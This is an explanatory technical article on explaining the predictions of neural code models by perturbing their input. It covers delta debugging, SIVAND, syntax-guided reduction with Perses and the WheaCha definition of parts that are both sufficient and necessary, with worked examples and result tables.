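# Explaining code models by changing their input: removal, mutation and counterfactual methods

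## Code models and the questions an explanation can answer

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input or produces it as output. Programmers use code models to find bugs, describe unfamiliar code, suggest names and, increasingly, write whole programs. The output comes without an explanation, and nobody can simply read one off the network's parameters, since even a small model has many millions of them. One way to look for an explanation is to change the input program and keep the network fixed. A researcher deletes a line, renames a variable or swaps an operator, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If the model named a method addItem but names it something else after the researcher deletes a line, that line affected the name.

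Any deliberate change of this sort is called a perturbation. A removal deletes or blanks out part of the program, and a mutation rewrites part of it by a fixed rule, such as renaming every variable. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) sorts the literature into edits to the input and two kinds of method that look inside the model, which are readouts of its internal representations and interventions on its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it computes). Edits to the input work on any model a researcher can query. They show how the output varies with the input, but they don't show how the model computes one from the other.

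### The tasks

Early experiments often use method name prediction, in which a model sees the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class) and predicts its name. *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the same name, trained on about 14 million methods. For a method that copies an array back to front, the model's top suggestion is reverseArray. The task suits explanation work because the answer is short and a person can judge it at a glance. A drawback is that several names can be right. For a method that checks whether a collection holds an item, code2vec's suggestions include contains, containsExact and matches. An experiment that treats every new name as a changed prediction will therefore count a switch from contains to containsExact as a change.

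Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, introduced variable misuse detection. A program with this kind of bug compiles but uses the wrong variable somewhere, often because somebody copied a line and forgot to change a name. Their model found one in RavenDB, an open-source database, where a test fetched an object called clazz and checked that it existed, then fetched another called first and checked clazz again instead of first. In the original task, the model is given the position and picks from the variables that would compile there. The best version picked correctly 85.5% of the time. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, used a harder version in which the model must also find the position. It returns one pointer to the misused variable and another to a place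 where the correct variable occurs. If there is no bug, the first pointer goes to a default token.

A vulnerability detector takes a piece of code, usually one function, and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. Deleting code can make the detector's output hard to interpret. If the deleted line contained the flaw, the function may now be safe, and a good detector should change its classification.

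In summarization, the model writes a short description of a piece of code. In code generation, it writes code from a description in words or from the opening lines of a function. Neither task has a fixed list of answers. A summary can change its wording and keep its meaning, so anyone who perturbs the input must first decide how much the output has to differ to count as changed. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, score summaries by their overlap with a reference description and judge completed code by running it against tests, where two programs that share almost no tokens can get the same result.

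### From program text to prediction score

Models read a program as tokens, the units into which its text is split, such as names, brackets, operators and constants. The statement `x = 7;` has four tokens: `x`, `=`, `7` and `;`. Many models split long names further, so `classTypes` becomes `class` and `types`. A parser can also use the language's grammar to build a syntax tree, which places expressions under the statements that contain them and smaller expressions under larger ones. The tree for `x = 7;` has an assignment at the top and two leaves below it, the name `x` and the integer `7`.

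Path-based models work from this tree. code2vec lists the paths between leaves (for example, from x up to the assignment and down to 7) and turns each path, with the tokens at its ends, into a vector. A learned weighted average then combines these vectors into one for the whole method. The model ignores the order of the paths. It also needs code that parses, which limits what a researcher can delete.

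Graph networks keep the tree and add edges to it. In the model of Allamanis and colleagues, the added edges link each token to the next one, each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or wrote it, and each assigned variable to the variables its value comes from. The nodes then pass vectors to their neighbours for eight rounds, so each ends up with information about the nodes around it.

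BERT-style models, named after a language model that Google published in 2018, read code as a flat sequence of tokens rather than as a tree. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained one such model, *CodeBERT*, partly on functions joined end to end with their documentation. In part of the training, they hid 15% of the tokens, and the model had to predict them from the context on both sides. A user then trains the model a little further on a specific task.

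Today's large language models also read one flat sequence, but users can put any text in it, including instructions, working or broken code, error messages and worked examples. The models generate their output one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it.

All these networks assign probabilities to possible outputs. In code2vec the step works as follows. The model takes the dot product of the method's vector v with a learned vector t for each name it knows, then exponentiates the results and divides by their sum:

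q(name) = exp(v · t_name) / Σ exp(v · t_other), with the sum running over all known names.

The prediction score is the probability that the model assigns to the output it chooses. *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020) reports that code2vec predicts the name swap with a score of 95.47% for a method that exchanges two integers through a temporary variable. Because the scores for all names add up to 1, deleting code can lower a name's score either by removing evidence for that name or by leaving code that fits another name better. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

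### Access to the model

With white-box access, a researcher can read a network's parameters, its attention weights (how strongly it draws on each part of the input) and its gradients (how fast the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that encode the input). Black-box access only lets the researcher submit a program and see the model's output. Methods that change the program need only black-box access. Rabin and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because explanation methods that depend on the parameters are hard for an average programmer to use.

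Methods that change the input need more computing time because the model must run again for every altered program. Methods that send a signal backwards through the network can score all parts of the input in a single pass, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

Some black-box services return a probability with each output, and others return only text. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, object that several earlier methods for code models need internal states or token-level scores, which rules out many proprietary systems. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, needs only the output text. It leaves out parts of the prompt and measures how similar the new output is to the original. The parts it removes are larger than tokens, such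 as the task description or a single constraint, because developers do not reason one token at a time. Vitale and colleagues also note that a large language model can give different answers to the same prompt. An output that changes after a deletion might have changed anyway, so it makes sense to run the model on the unaltered prompt several times before deleting anything.

Most of the founding experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are tiny by current standards. CodeBERT, for example, has 125 million parameters. When Rabin and colleagues trained code2vec from scratch, it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 38 out of 100 on method names, and their recurrent network located and repaired a misused variable in 52% of cases. No percentage measured on code2vec carries over to the strongest models at the end of 2026, which work as agents that write, run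 and correct code. These agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

Some of the behaviour may carry over to current systems. Shen and colleagues included four larger models in their tests, among them GPT-4o-mini and the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and renamed variables and functions without changing what the code did. Performance generally fell as the names became misleading or less informative. However, all four models came out in 2024, so the result is only suggestive for current systems.

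### One prediction, several questions

Someone who sets out to explain a prediction has to decide first what they want to know about it. A toy case shows how much hangs on this. A method consists of three statements, A, B and C, and a model names it addItem. A might be a call that adds an element to a list, B a log message with the words "add item" in it, and C a check on the list's size. Suppose that the model's behaviour is fully known and follows one of two rules. Under rule 1 it predicts addItem if A or B is present. Under rule 2 it needs both. C plays no part in either. There are eight ways to keep or delete the three statements:

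| Statements kept | Rule 1 (A or B) | Rule 2 (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | addItem | addItem |
| A, B | addItem | addItem |
| A, C | addItem | another name |
| B, C | addItem | another name |
| A | addItem | another name |
| B | addItem | another name |
| C | another name | another name |
| none | another name | another name |

The obvious experiment is to delete one statement at a time. Under rule 2, this correctly identifies the statements that matter, since the prediction flips when either A or B is deleted but not when C is. Under rule 1, no single deletion changes the prediction, because either A or B is enough to produce it. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that no statement matters, although the prediction depends entirely on A and B. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to saturate the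 output, so setting one of them to zero changes nothing.

M(P) denotes the model's prediction on program P. A part S of the program is sufficient if S alone yields the original prediction, M(S) = M(P). It is necessary if removing S changes the prediction, M(P without S) ≠ M(P). *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) uses both conditions in this form. S is sufficient exactly when the rest of the program is not necessary, because removing the rest leaves S.

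Under rule 1, the smallest sufficient part is either A alone or B alone, so a search that returns only one misses the other. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports this problem in experiments on images. When either of two patches was enough to produce the output, Extremal Perturbation, a method that looks for a small region that preserves the prediction, tended to select only one. Under rule 2, neither statement is enough alone, so the smallest sufficient part is A and B together.

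For the smallest necessary part, the answers are reversed. Flipping the prediction requires removing both A and B under rule 1, but only one of them under rule 2, so A alone and B alone are each a correct answer under rule 2. Calling the pair "necessary" under rule 1 can mislead, because the model can do without either one as long as the other remains.

This exchange holds in general. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) treat sufficient parts as answers to "why this prediction?" and flipping parts as answers to "why not another one?". They prove that the minimal parts of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal parts of the other kind. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of those sets. Under rule 1, the minimal sufficient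 parts are {A} and {B}, and their only minimal hitting set is {A, B}. Under rule 2, the only minimal sufficient part is {A, B}, and its minimal hitting sets are {A} and {B}.

A researcher can also require the part to be both sufficient and necessary. The whole program always qualifies, provided that the model predicts something else for an empty one, so Wang and colleagues add that the part must be as small as possible. In the toy case, the answer is A with B under either rule. A alone is sufficient but not necessary under rule 1, because B remains when A is removed, and necessary but not sufficient under rule 2. The combined answer includes all the code that matters, which single deletions missed under rule 1. But because it is the same for both rules, it doesn't show whether the prediction requires both parts or either one alone is enough, which a programmer about to delete the log message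 would want to know.

The yes-or-no tests have graded versions. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the sufficiency of a condition as the probability of the label given the condition, and its necessity as the probability of the condition given the label. They compare these to precision and recall. If the condition is "A is present" and the eight rows of the table are weighted equally, its sufficiency under rule 1 is 4/4 and its necessity is 4/6, because B produces the label without A in two of the six rows with the label. Under rule 2, its sufficiency drops to 2/4 and its necessity rises to 2/2. These figures need a baseline. For example, "C is present" has a sufficiency of 3/4 under rule 1, but that is no higher than the share of all rows that have the label.

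*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines necessity by the model's numerical output instead. A part is necessary if removing it brings the average output close to a baseline, which is the model's average output when it has no information about the input. A prediction can flip without meeting this condition. If the score for addItem falls from 0.74 to 0.40 and another name overtakes it at 0.45, the prediction has flipped, but the remaining code may still contain plenty of evidence for addItem.

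Real models can also behave in ways that neither toy rule allows. Wang and colleagues examined a method that a graph network called seq-GNN names addItem, with a score of 0.743. One statement in the method writes "Add item;" to a log. That statement is sufficient alone to yield addItem, but removing it from the full method leaves the scores of the top five names almost unchanged. The short call `mItems.add()` alone also yields addItem. Under rule 1, with the call as A and the log message as B, removing the call would not change the prediction, because the message would still be there. But when the researchers removed the call, the prediction changed to retQueue, which shows that the message is sufficient by itself but not when combined with the rest of the code.

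The hitting-set theorem does not cover such a case. Ignatiev and colleagues define a sufficient part as one that guarantees the prediction whatever values the rest of the input takes. Under that strict definition, every sufficient part must overlap with every part whose removal flips the prediction, but the log message and the call to add do not overlap. Running the model on the log message alone tests only one setting of the rest, its absence, which is much weaker than a guarantee. With a real code model, nobody can safely infer the necessary parts from sufficient ones found by deletion, so each candidate necessary part has to be tested on the model.

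Two methods can therefore point to different code for the same prediction and both be correct, because they answer different questions. Which question to ask depends on how the explanation will be used. A programmer who suspects that a model looks only at a telltale name will learn most from the smallest sufficient part. If that part is little more than the name, the model didn't need the rest of the program to make its prediction. A developer whose function has been flagged by a vulnerability detector is more likely to want to know what change would remove the flag. A claim about a model's general behaviour needs evidence from many programs, since one explained prediction may be a fluke. The table matches common questions to methods and gives the minimum output each requires from the model.

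| Question | Kind of method | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| How much does each part contribute to the output? | Attribution scores from removals, including Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts | A prediction score, or text to compare |
| What is the least code that still yields the prediction? | Reduction, for instance by delta debugging, which deletes chunks for as long as the prediction holds | The prediction |
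| Which small part is both sufficient and necessary? | A search that runs the model on the part and on the program without it | The prediction |
| What small, realistic change would lead to a different prediction? | Counterfactual explanation | The prediction |
| Does the model respond to this kind of code in general? | The same mutation applied to many programs | Predictions for the whole set |

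## Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

Running the model on every possible selection of tokens would find the least code that still yields a prediction, but a method of 76 tokens, about the average in the Java experiments below, has 2^76 selections, or roughly 7.6 × 10^22. Software testers faced the same problem when shrinking inputs that cause crashes. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) started from an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Their tool deleted parts of the page, printed the rest and kept a deletion only if the browser still crashed. After 57 runs one line was left, and a second pass over its characters cut it down to `<SELECT>`. The same search works on a code model if the test is whether the model still makes the same prediction.

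### Delta debugging

Zeller and Hildebrandt call the approach delta debugging and the algorithm ddmin. It treats the program as a list of units, which may be characters, tokens or lines. The full program must yield the prediction and the empty one must not. The search begins with n = 2 and goes as follows:

1. Split the current program into n chunks of about equal size.
2. Run the model on each chunk alone. If a chunk yields the prediction, it becomes the current program, and the search returns to step 1 with n = 2.
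3. If no chunk does, run the model on each complement, which is the current program without one chunk. If a complement yields the prediction, it becomes the current program, and n goes down by one (but never below 2), so the chunks keep their size.
4. If no complement does either, double n and return to step 1. The number of chunks can't exceed the number of units.
5. Stop when every chunk is a single unit and all the tests have failed.

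The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining unit changes the prediction. This follows from the stopping rule, because ddmin tries each of those deletions in its last round. Zeller and Hildebrandt also allow a test to be "unresolved". For a code model, a candidate that doesn't parse counts as unresolved, and ddmin treats it like a candidate that lost the prediction.

Suppose that a program has eight units and the model makes its prediction exactly when units 3 and 6 are both present. These are all the queries that ddmin sends to the model:

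| Query | Units kept | Where the candidate comes from | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | first half | lost |
| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | second half | lost |
| 3 | 1 2 | quarter | lost |
| 4 | 3 4 | quarter | lost |
| 5 | 5 6 | quarter | lost |
| 6 | 7 8 | quarter | lost |
| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | all but 1 2 | holds |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | current program without 5 6 | lost |
| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | current program without 7 8 | holds |
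| 10 | 3 | single unit | lost |
| 11 | 4 | single unit | lost |
| 12 | 5 | single unit | lost |
| 13 | 6 | single unit | lost |
| 14 | 4 5 6 | current program without 3 | lost |
| 15 | 3 5 6 | current program without 4 | holds |
| 16 | 3 6 | current program without 5 | holds |

Units 3 and 6 lie in different halves, so no chunk succeeds alone and every reduction comes from a complement. The table leaves out repeated queries. After query 7, for example, the algorithm tests 3 4, 5 6 and 7 8 again, and a sensible implementation reuses the earlier results. Without stored results, the same run would take 34 queries.

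### The worst case, and why 1-minimal is not smallest

If the prediction requires only one unit, and every candidate containing that unit yields the prediction, ddmin becomes a binary search and takes at most 2 log₂ N tests for a program of N units, or six tests for eight units.

The worst case has two phases. First, every test fails until the chunks are single units. These rounds take 4, 8, 16 tests and so on, for a total of at most about 4N. Then each round finds one deletable unit, on the last complement it tries. A round with k units left takes 2k tests (k units alone and k complements), and k runs from N − 1 down to 1, which gives N² − N. The total is N² + 3N, or 88 tests for eight units and 6,004 for a method of 76 tokens. Real runs stay far below this bound, but the quadratic term explains why people who use the method worry about long inputs.

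One reason a 1-minimal program can be larger than necessary is that some units can only be deleted together. In `return (x);`, deleting either bracket leaves code that doesn't parse, while deleting both leaves `return x;`. Since the brackets aren't adjacent, no chunk contains both of them without the x. Checking every smaller selection of a result with m units would take 2^m − 2 tests, so ddmin checks only the single deletions from it.

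The other reason is that the search can keep the wrong part of the program. Suppose the model makes its prediction if unit 6 is present, or if units 3 and 4 are present together. In query 1, the model makes the same prediction on the first half, so ddmin discards the second half, which contains unit 6. Four queries later it returns units 3 and 4. Neither can be removed without losing the prediction, but unit 6 alone would have been enough. The result depends on the order of the tests. *Delta Debugging*, an online tutorial, describes a variant that tries complements before chunks. On this example, that variant would start by deleting the first half and end with unit 6.

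### SIVAND

Rabin and colleagues brought ddmin to code models in 2021 with a tool called SIVAND. They tested it on method naming and variable misuse, with two models for each task. The method-naming models were code2vec and code2seq, which takes the same kind of tree paths as code2vec but generates the name piece by piece. The variable-misuse models were a recurrent network, which processes tokens in sequence, and a small transformer, the type of network behind CodeBERT and today's large language models.

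They reduced 1,000 Java methods whose names were predicted correctly token by token, and about 500 character by character, which was slower. For variable misuse, they used 2,000 Python functions that both models had judged correctly, half of them with an artificially inserted bug. They also reduced programs that the models got wrong, about 500 for each method-name model and 1,000 for each variable-misuse model.

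Their main example is an Android method that code2vec correctly names onCreate. Its body calls `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState)` and then `setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails)`. A programmer might recognise the name from the call to the parent class or from the Android-specific parts. SIVAND deleted characters as follows:

| Step | Code left | Score for onCreate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | `void onCreate(Bundle savceState) { super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 1.0 |
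| 10 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 0.99 |
| 13 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte); View(s); }` | 0.98 |
| 15 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte);(s); }` | 0.62 |
| 18 | `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 0.46 |
| 27 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 0.86 |
| 29 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |

The first onCreate in each row is the method's name, which is hidden from the model because the model has to predict it. The call to onCreate in the body is the only strong clue left at the end. The word super shrinks to a single letter by step 10 and the score hardly changes, so the prediction didn't depend on the link to the parent class. It didn't depend on the Android-specific call either, which has lost most of its name by step 13.

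The score falls to 0.46, then recovers to 0.86 after further deletions. Rabin and colleagues suggest that it dips because the code becomes increasingly irregular. That fits the table, since the stray second semicolon in step 18 is gone by step 27. So a falling score during a reduction doesn't necessarily mean that the search has deleted evidence for the prediction.

The final program also shows the limits of 1-minimality. Deleting only the `s` leaves a call that starts with a dot and doesn't parse, and deleting only the dot turns the call into `sonCreate()`. Deleting both would leave a plain call to `onCreate()`, which might well keep the prediction, but 1-minimality doesn't require testing that deletion.

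Averaged over the correctly predicted programs, the token-level results were:

| Model | Removable tokens deleted | Candidates per program | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 62.4% | 351 | 106 |
| code2seq | 61.2% | 355 | 59 |
| Recurrent network | 93.6% | 237 | 3.7 |
| Transformer | 89.4% | 241 | 3.0 |

The percentages for the two tasks aren't directly comparable. In variable misuse, SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable, because the model's answer points to one of them. The percentage covers only the other tokens, and the recurrent network needed just a few of those on average. In method naming, each reduced program had to parse, and Rabin and colleagues note that the smallest valid program is hard to determine. Some of the 38% that remained is probably punctuation that Java requires.

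The candidate counts support this reading. Of the 351 candidates that SIVAND built for an average method with code2vec, only 37 parsed, and the model predicted the same name for 34 of those. So about three candidates per method failed because the prediction changed, and more than 300 failed because they weren't valid Java. An average method had about 29 tokens left at the end. If the averages are typical, most of those tokens remained because removing them would have broken the syntax, and only a few because removing them would have changed the prediction. Treating every surviving token as evidence about the model therefore gives far too much weight to brackets and type names.

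Programs with wrong predictions shrank about as much as those with right ones, by 64.8% compared with 62.9% on average across all models. (These figures are lower than expected from the table, presumably because they count all tokens and not only the removable ones.) A short reduced program therefore doesn't indicate whether the prediction is correct.

The reduced programs can still show how two models differ. In one Python function, the artificial bug passes the variable mtime to a call that should receive name. The recurrent network's reduced version keeps mainly the faulty call. The transformer's keeps a later line that assigns a value to mtime, which is odd because the function has already used that variable. Both are reasonable clues to the bug, although a person would struggle to read either fragment.

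Rabin and colleagues conclude that their models rely on small syntactic patterns and make little use of the function as a whole. The results show that a few patterns are sufficient for the prediction, but not that they are necessary. Reduction also works better for some models than others. If a model based its prediction on the number of lines, SIVAND could delete little, and the remaining code would not reveal why the model made that prediction.

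### Units, valid code and the test

The choice of which units ddmin deletes can change the explanation of a code model's prediction. Rabin and colleagues reduced a method that code2vec names `main`. Deleting nodes of the syntax tree left `void f (String args) {}`, which points to the method's signature and the name of its argument. Deleting characters left a fragment that included a call to something named `Main` in the body. Each fragment is enough for code2vec to predict `main`, but a single run would have revealed only one of them.

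Deleting characters shrinks a program the most. In the method-name experiments, it let SIVAND remove another 10 to 20% of a program's characters compared with deleting tokens. But it also creates many more candidates and cuts names into pieces that no programmer would write. Deleting tokens keeps names whole but can still leave brackets unbalanced. Deleting tree nodes avoids broken syntax, provided that the original program parses.

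code2vec and code2seq leave no choice about validity, since they only accept code that parses. The recurrent network and the transformer accept any sequence of tokens, and there the researcher can choose. Allowing broken code gives smaller results and saves the time spent on parsing, but the model then has to judge text unlike anything in its training data.

The third choice is the test each candidate must pass. SIVAND checks only whether the top prediction stays the same, which is why it could accept the onCreate candidate at 0.46. A researcher could also require a minimum score. A minimum of 0.5 would have ruled out that candidate, and the search might then have ended with a different program, even though the final program scored 0.79 and would have passed. For code2vec and code2seq, a moderate minimum would probably change few results, because their scores mostly stayed high until the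 last successful deletion, after which one more deletion changed the prediction.

Stricter tests preserve more of the input. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the 2002 paper, Zeller reduced random text that crashed the Unix tool flex. The reduced text had 2,121 characters when any crash counted, and 6,749 when the crash also had to happen at the same point in the program. The size of a reduced program therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the test it had to pass.

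### Deleting along the syntax tree

Most of the candidates SIVAND built for the method-name task failed to parse. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) builds only candidates that parse, with Perses, a reducer that compiler developers use. Perses parses the program and walks through its syntax tree. Wherever the grammar allows the program to do without a node, Perses deletes the node and everything below it, runs the model, and keeps the deletion if the prediction holds. Because one deletion can make another possible, it repeats the walk until it can delete nothing more. The result is 1-tree-minimal, which means that deleting any one remaining node would either break the grammar or change the prediction.

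They compared Perses with token-level SIVAND on code2vec and code2seq, using 350 Java methods: 100 with very common names, 100 with rare names, 100 with fewer than ten lines and 50 with about a hundred lines. On average, Perses removed 20% more tokens and took 70% fewer steps. It removed about 30% more tokens from the large methods and 5% more from those with rare names. The average time for large methods fell from around 17 minutes with SIVAND to 8 with Perses. All of the candidates Perses generated were valid, compared with about 10% of SIVAND's.

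Although the tree-based search has fewer possible moves, it ends with smaller programs, probably because it avoids the problem with the brackets in `return (x);`. An `if` statement has a keyword, brackets, a condition and braces, and a token-level search that tries to remove them one by one fails each time because the result is not valid syntax. A tree-based search can remove them all in one step because they belong to one node.

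The timing comparison leaves out the time spent loading the model, which the researchers' version of Perses did at every step and ddmin did only once. With a large model, loading could easily outweigh the time Perses saves, unless Perses is changed to load the model once. The ddmin runs sometimes got stuck when several candidates kept the prediction, so the researchers used a timer to move them on.

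They then looked for tokens that recur across methods with the same name. For each of the ten most common names, they counted a token as key if it remained in at least half of the reduced programs. With Perses, the key tokens for main under code2seq were void, String and args. The only key token for init was void. There were none for get, so no single token explains how code2seq recognises a method with that name.

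To check whether the key tokens matter in complete programs, Rabin and colleagues renamed variables to `var`, one at a time. With code2seq and the Perses results, renaming any variable in the original methods changed 14% of predictions, and renaming only key variables changed 38%. This shows that reduction had found names the model relied on even with the rest of the code in place. In the reduced programs, renaming changed 65% of predictions. That figure is less informative, because the prediction for a program with so little code left can be expected to change easily.

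### The cost of the queries

The time all these queries take became a problem for Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Code Is Healthy*, when they wanted to compare SIVAND with DietCode, their own method for shortening the input to CodeBERT. They had more than a million functions to process and estimated that SIVAND would need over 30,000 hours. In a sample of 50 functions, it took 104 minutes for Java and 77 for Python. That is roughly two minutes per function, close to what SIVAND's developers had measured for code2vec.

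DietCode avoids the search by working out in advance which kinds of statements and tokens receive the most attention from CodeBERT, then cutting each function to a fixed length on that basis. At 60% of the original length, the computation required fell by about 40%. The score for finding the right Java function for a query fell from 0.74 to 0.71 (1 would mean that the right function always came first). But DietCode doesn't check whether each prediction stays the same, so its output doesn't explain individual predictions. The search's computing time rules it out for somebody who wants to shorten a whole training set. It matters much less to a programmer with one puzzling prediction, who can wait two minutes, or to a researcher who can draw a sample of a few hundred programs.

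Reducing a long prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 100 million queries in the worst case, although the search could find a single decisive token in fewer than 27. To lower the number of queries, the researcher can start with larger units. If the prompt is first split into 100 blocks, that pass takes at most 10,300 queries, and a second pass can then work on the tokens in the surviving blocks. Zeller and Hildebrandt did the same with Mozilla, reducing lines first and then characters. The candidates within a round are independent, so a model can also process them in parallel.

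### Newer reducers and large language models

Most recent work on reducers still targets crashes and compiler bugs. Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SimP*, found that tree-based reducers spend much of their time on the last few tokens. On one compiler bug, a reducer called LPR cut a program from about 51,000 tokens to 390 in 20 minutes, then took another 38 minutes to reach 110. Late in a run, progress often requires coordinated changes, such as deleting a function together with every call to it, which a reducer can't do by deleting one node at a time. SimP uses Perses for the early reduction, then asks a large language model to write smaller programs that trigger the same bug. It was 1.75 times as fast on average as existing reducers, for less than 50 cents per task in model fees. *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further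 by letting language-model agents decide how to reduce each program, then stores what worked as reusable strategies.

Tools that use a language model to rewrite the program can introduce code that wasn't in the original. This doesn't matter to compiler developers, but it is a drawback for explaining a prediction. The result may be a short program with the same prediction, but it is not a sufficient part of the original, and it could get the prediction for a different reason. ddmin and SIVAND only delete code, so whatever remains was in the original program.

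*AutoDiDact* (2026) addresses the choice of units instead. It infers the units and their nesting from one failing input and the test for the failure, then passes them to an ordinary reducer. It is meant for inputs that make software fail, but it could also suit prompts that mix prose, code and error messages, for which no single grammar exists. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) uses reduction to help a model repair bugs, not to explain the model. A language model writes a reducer for each type of input, and another model uses the shortened failing test to repair the bug.

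Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied ddmin directly to prompts for six language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to turn descriptions of small Python functions into lists of logical constraints. The prompt included 1,749 characters of worked examples showing the format, and ddmin shortened only these. A shortened prompt passed if it produced the same logical expressions as the full prompt for two separate inputs, and did so again in a repeat run. If the answers varied between runs, the result was "unresolved" and the deletion was rejected. Without the repeat run, the search could have kept a bad deletion after one lucky answer and built on it.

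On average, 65.3% of the prompt's characters could be removed, ranging from 38.4% to 87.3%. Names of constraints and logical expressions tended to remain, while ordinary prose was removed. The two largest models allowed the most deletion, at 86% and 79%, compared with 52% for the smallest. But a model with 9 billion parameters allowed more deletion than one with 24 billion, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

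The deleted text consisted of examples of how to do a task, and a more capable model may need less instruction, so the high figures don't prove that larger models take more shortcuts. In SIVAND's experiments, by contrast, the deleted text came from the program that the model had to judge. Alfageeh and colleagues also used only one set of examples and one task, so their percentages are weak evidence of how far the input could shrink when a current model reviews or repairs real code.

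## Finding parts that are both sufficient and necessary

ddmin and the tools built on it stop at code that is enough for a prediction. They never delete that code from the full program to see whether the prediction goes away. Wang, Wang and Wang built this second test into the search. They posted their method, WheaCha, in 2021 and published it two years later at a programming conference, where the schedule of SPLASH (2023) lists it as *An Explanation Method for Models of Code*. The name comes from wheat and chaff. The wheat is the part of the program that accounts for the prediction, and the chaff is everything else.

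Their objection to using reduction alone is based on the addItem method from the first section. The method fetches a list called mItems, returns early if a position is beyond the list's size, inserts an item with `mItems.add(position, genItem())`, sends a notification and writes "Add item;" to a log. A reducer can cut the method down to the log statement, which can mislead a programmer because seq-GNN predicts the same name when that statement is removed. The log statement therefore fails the necessity test, while the call to add passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity.

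### The definition

For a program P and a model M, the wheat is a part S that meets four conditions:

1. It is a constituent of P: it consists of statements or expressions whose tokens occur in P in the same order, possibly with gaps between them.
2. It is sufficient: M(S) = M(P).
3. It is necessary: M(P without S) ≠ M(P).
4. It is minimum: no part that meets the other three conditions has fewer tokens.

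The last condition is much stronger than 1-minimality, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because two parts of the same length can both qualify.

Removing a fragment S from a program P needs its own rule, because S can be part of a statement. Cutting `mItems.add()` out of `mItems.add(position, genItem())` leaves two arguments without a call. Wang and colleagues subtract S from P using syntax trees. They parse both, find the nodes the two trees share, and delete those nodes from P's tree. Any node left without a parent moves up to the node above the deleted fragment. In the example, that node is the method body, so `position` and `genItem()` become separate statements.

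This makes the test fair in one respect, because it removes only the wheat. The word "Item" in genItem is still there, yet the model no longer predicts addItem. However, a bare `position;` is not a legal Java statement, and turning an argument into a statement also changes the structure around it. Some of the effect attributed to the deleted code could come from this restructuring.

### Monotonicity, and how delta debugging gets stuck

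The simplest way to find wheat would be to run ddmin with both conditions as its test. Wang and colleagues tried this and found that it often stalls, because ddmin works best when its test is monotonic. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) defines monotonicity in software testing to mean that if an input doesn't cause the failure, no subset of it does either. For a code model, this would mean that a fragment that yields the prediction still yields it when more of the original program is added. seq-GNN breaks this rule on the addItem method, where it predicts the name from the log statement alone but not from the whole method without the call to add.

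Wang and colleagues extend the definition to cover both conditions. If a fragment p of P is sufficient and necessary for the label L, then every larger fragment p′ of P that contains p must be so too:

M(p) = L and M(P without p) ≠ L ⇒ M(p′) = L and M(P without p′) ≠ L

ddmin gains from this property whenever it deletes code that has nothing to do with the prediction. The wheat is still in what remains, so with a monotonic model the test passes and the deletion stands. Without monotonicity, the test can fail although the deleted code was irrelevant, and the irrelevant code stays in.

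Not counting punctuation, the addItem method has nineteen tokens. ddmin gets off to a good start. The last ten tokens pass both tests, and so do the first five of those ten, which form the fragment `size(); return; mItems.add(position);`. (The other five include the log statement, and they are sufficient but not necessary.) Then the search makes no further progress:

| Step | Tokens kept | Contains all of `mItems.add()`? | Condition that fails |
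|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | each of the five tokens alone | no | both |
| 6 | return, mItems, add, position | yes | sufficient |
| 7 | size, mItems, add, position | yes | sufficient |
| 8 | size, return, add, position | no | sufficient |
| 9 | size, return, mItems, position | no | sufficient |
| 10 | size, return, mItems, add | yes | sufficient |

The call `mItems.add()` meets both conditions on its own. The model keeps its prediction when size, return and position are all removed, but changes it when any one of them is removed alone. The search therefore ends with five tokens, although two would be enough. With a monotonic model, steps 6, 7 and 10 would have passed, and ddmin could have continued deleting.

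The result also depended partly on how ddmin happened to split the code. A fuller trace in the paper's appendix shows that when ddmin splits the five tokens, mItems falls into one chunk and add into the next, so it never tests the two together without other code.

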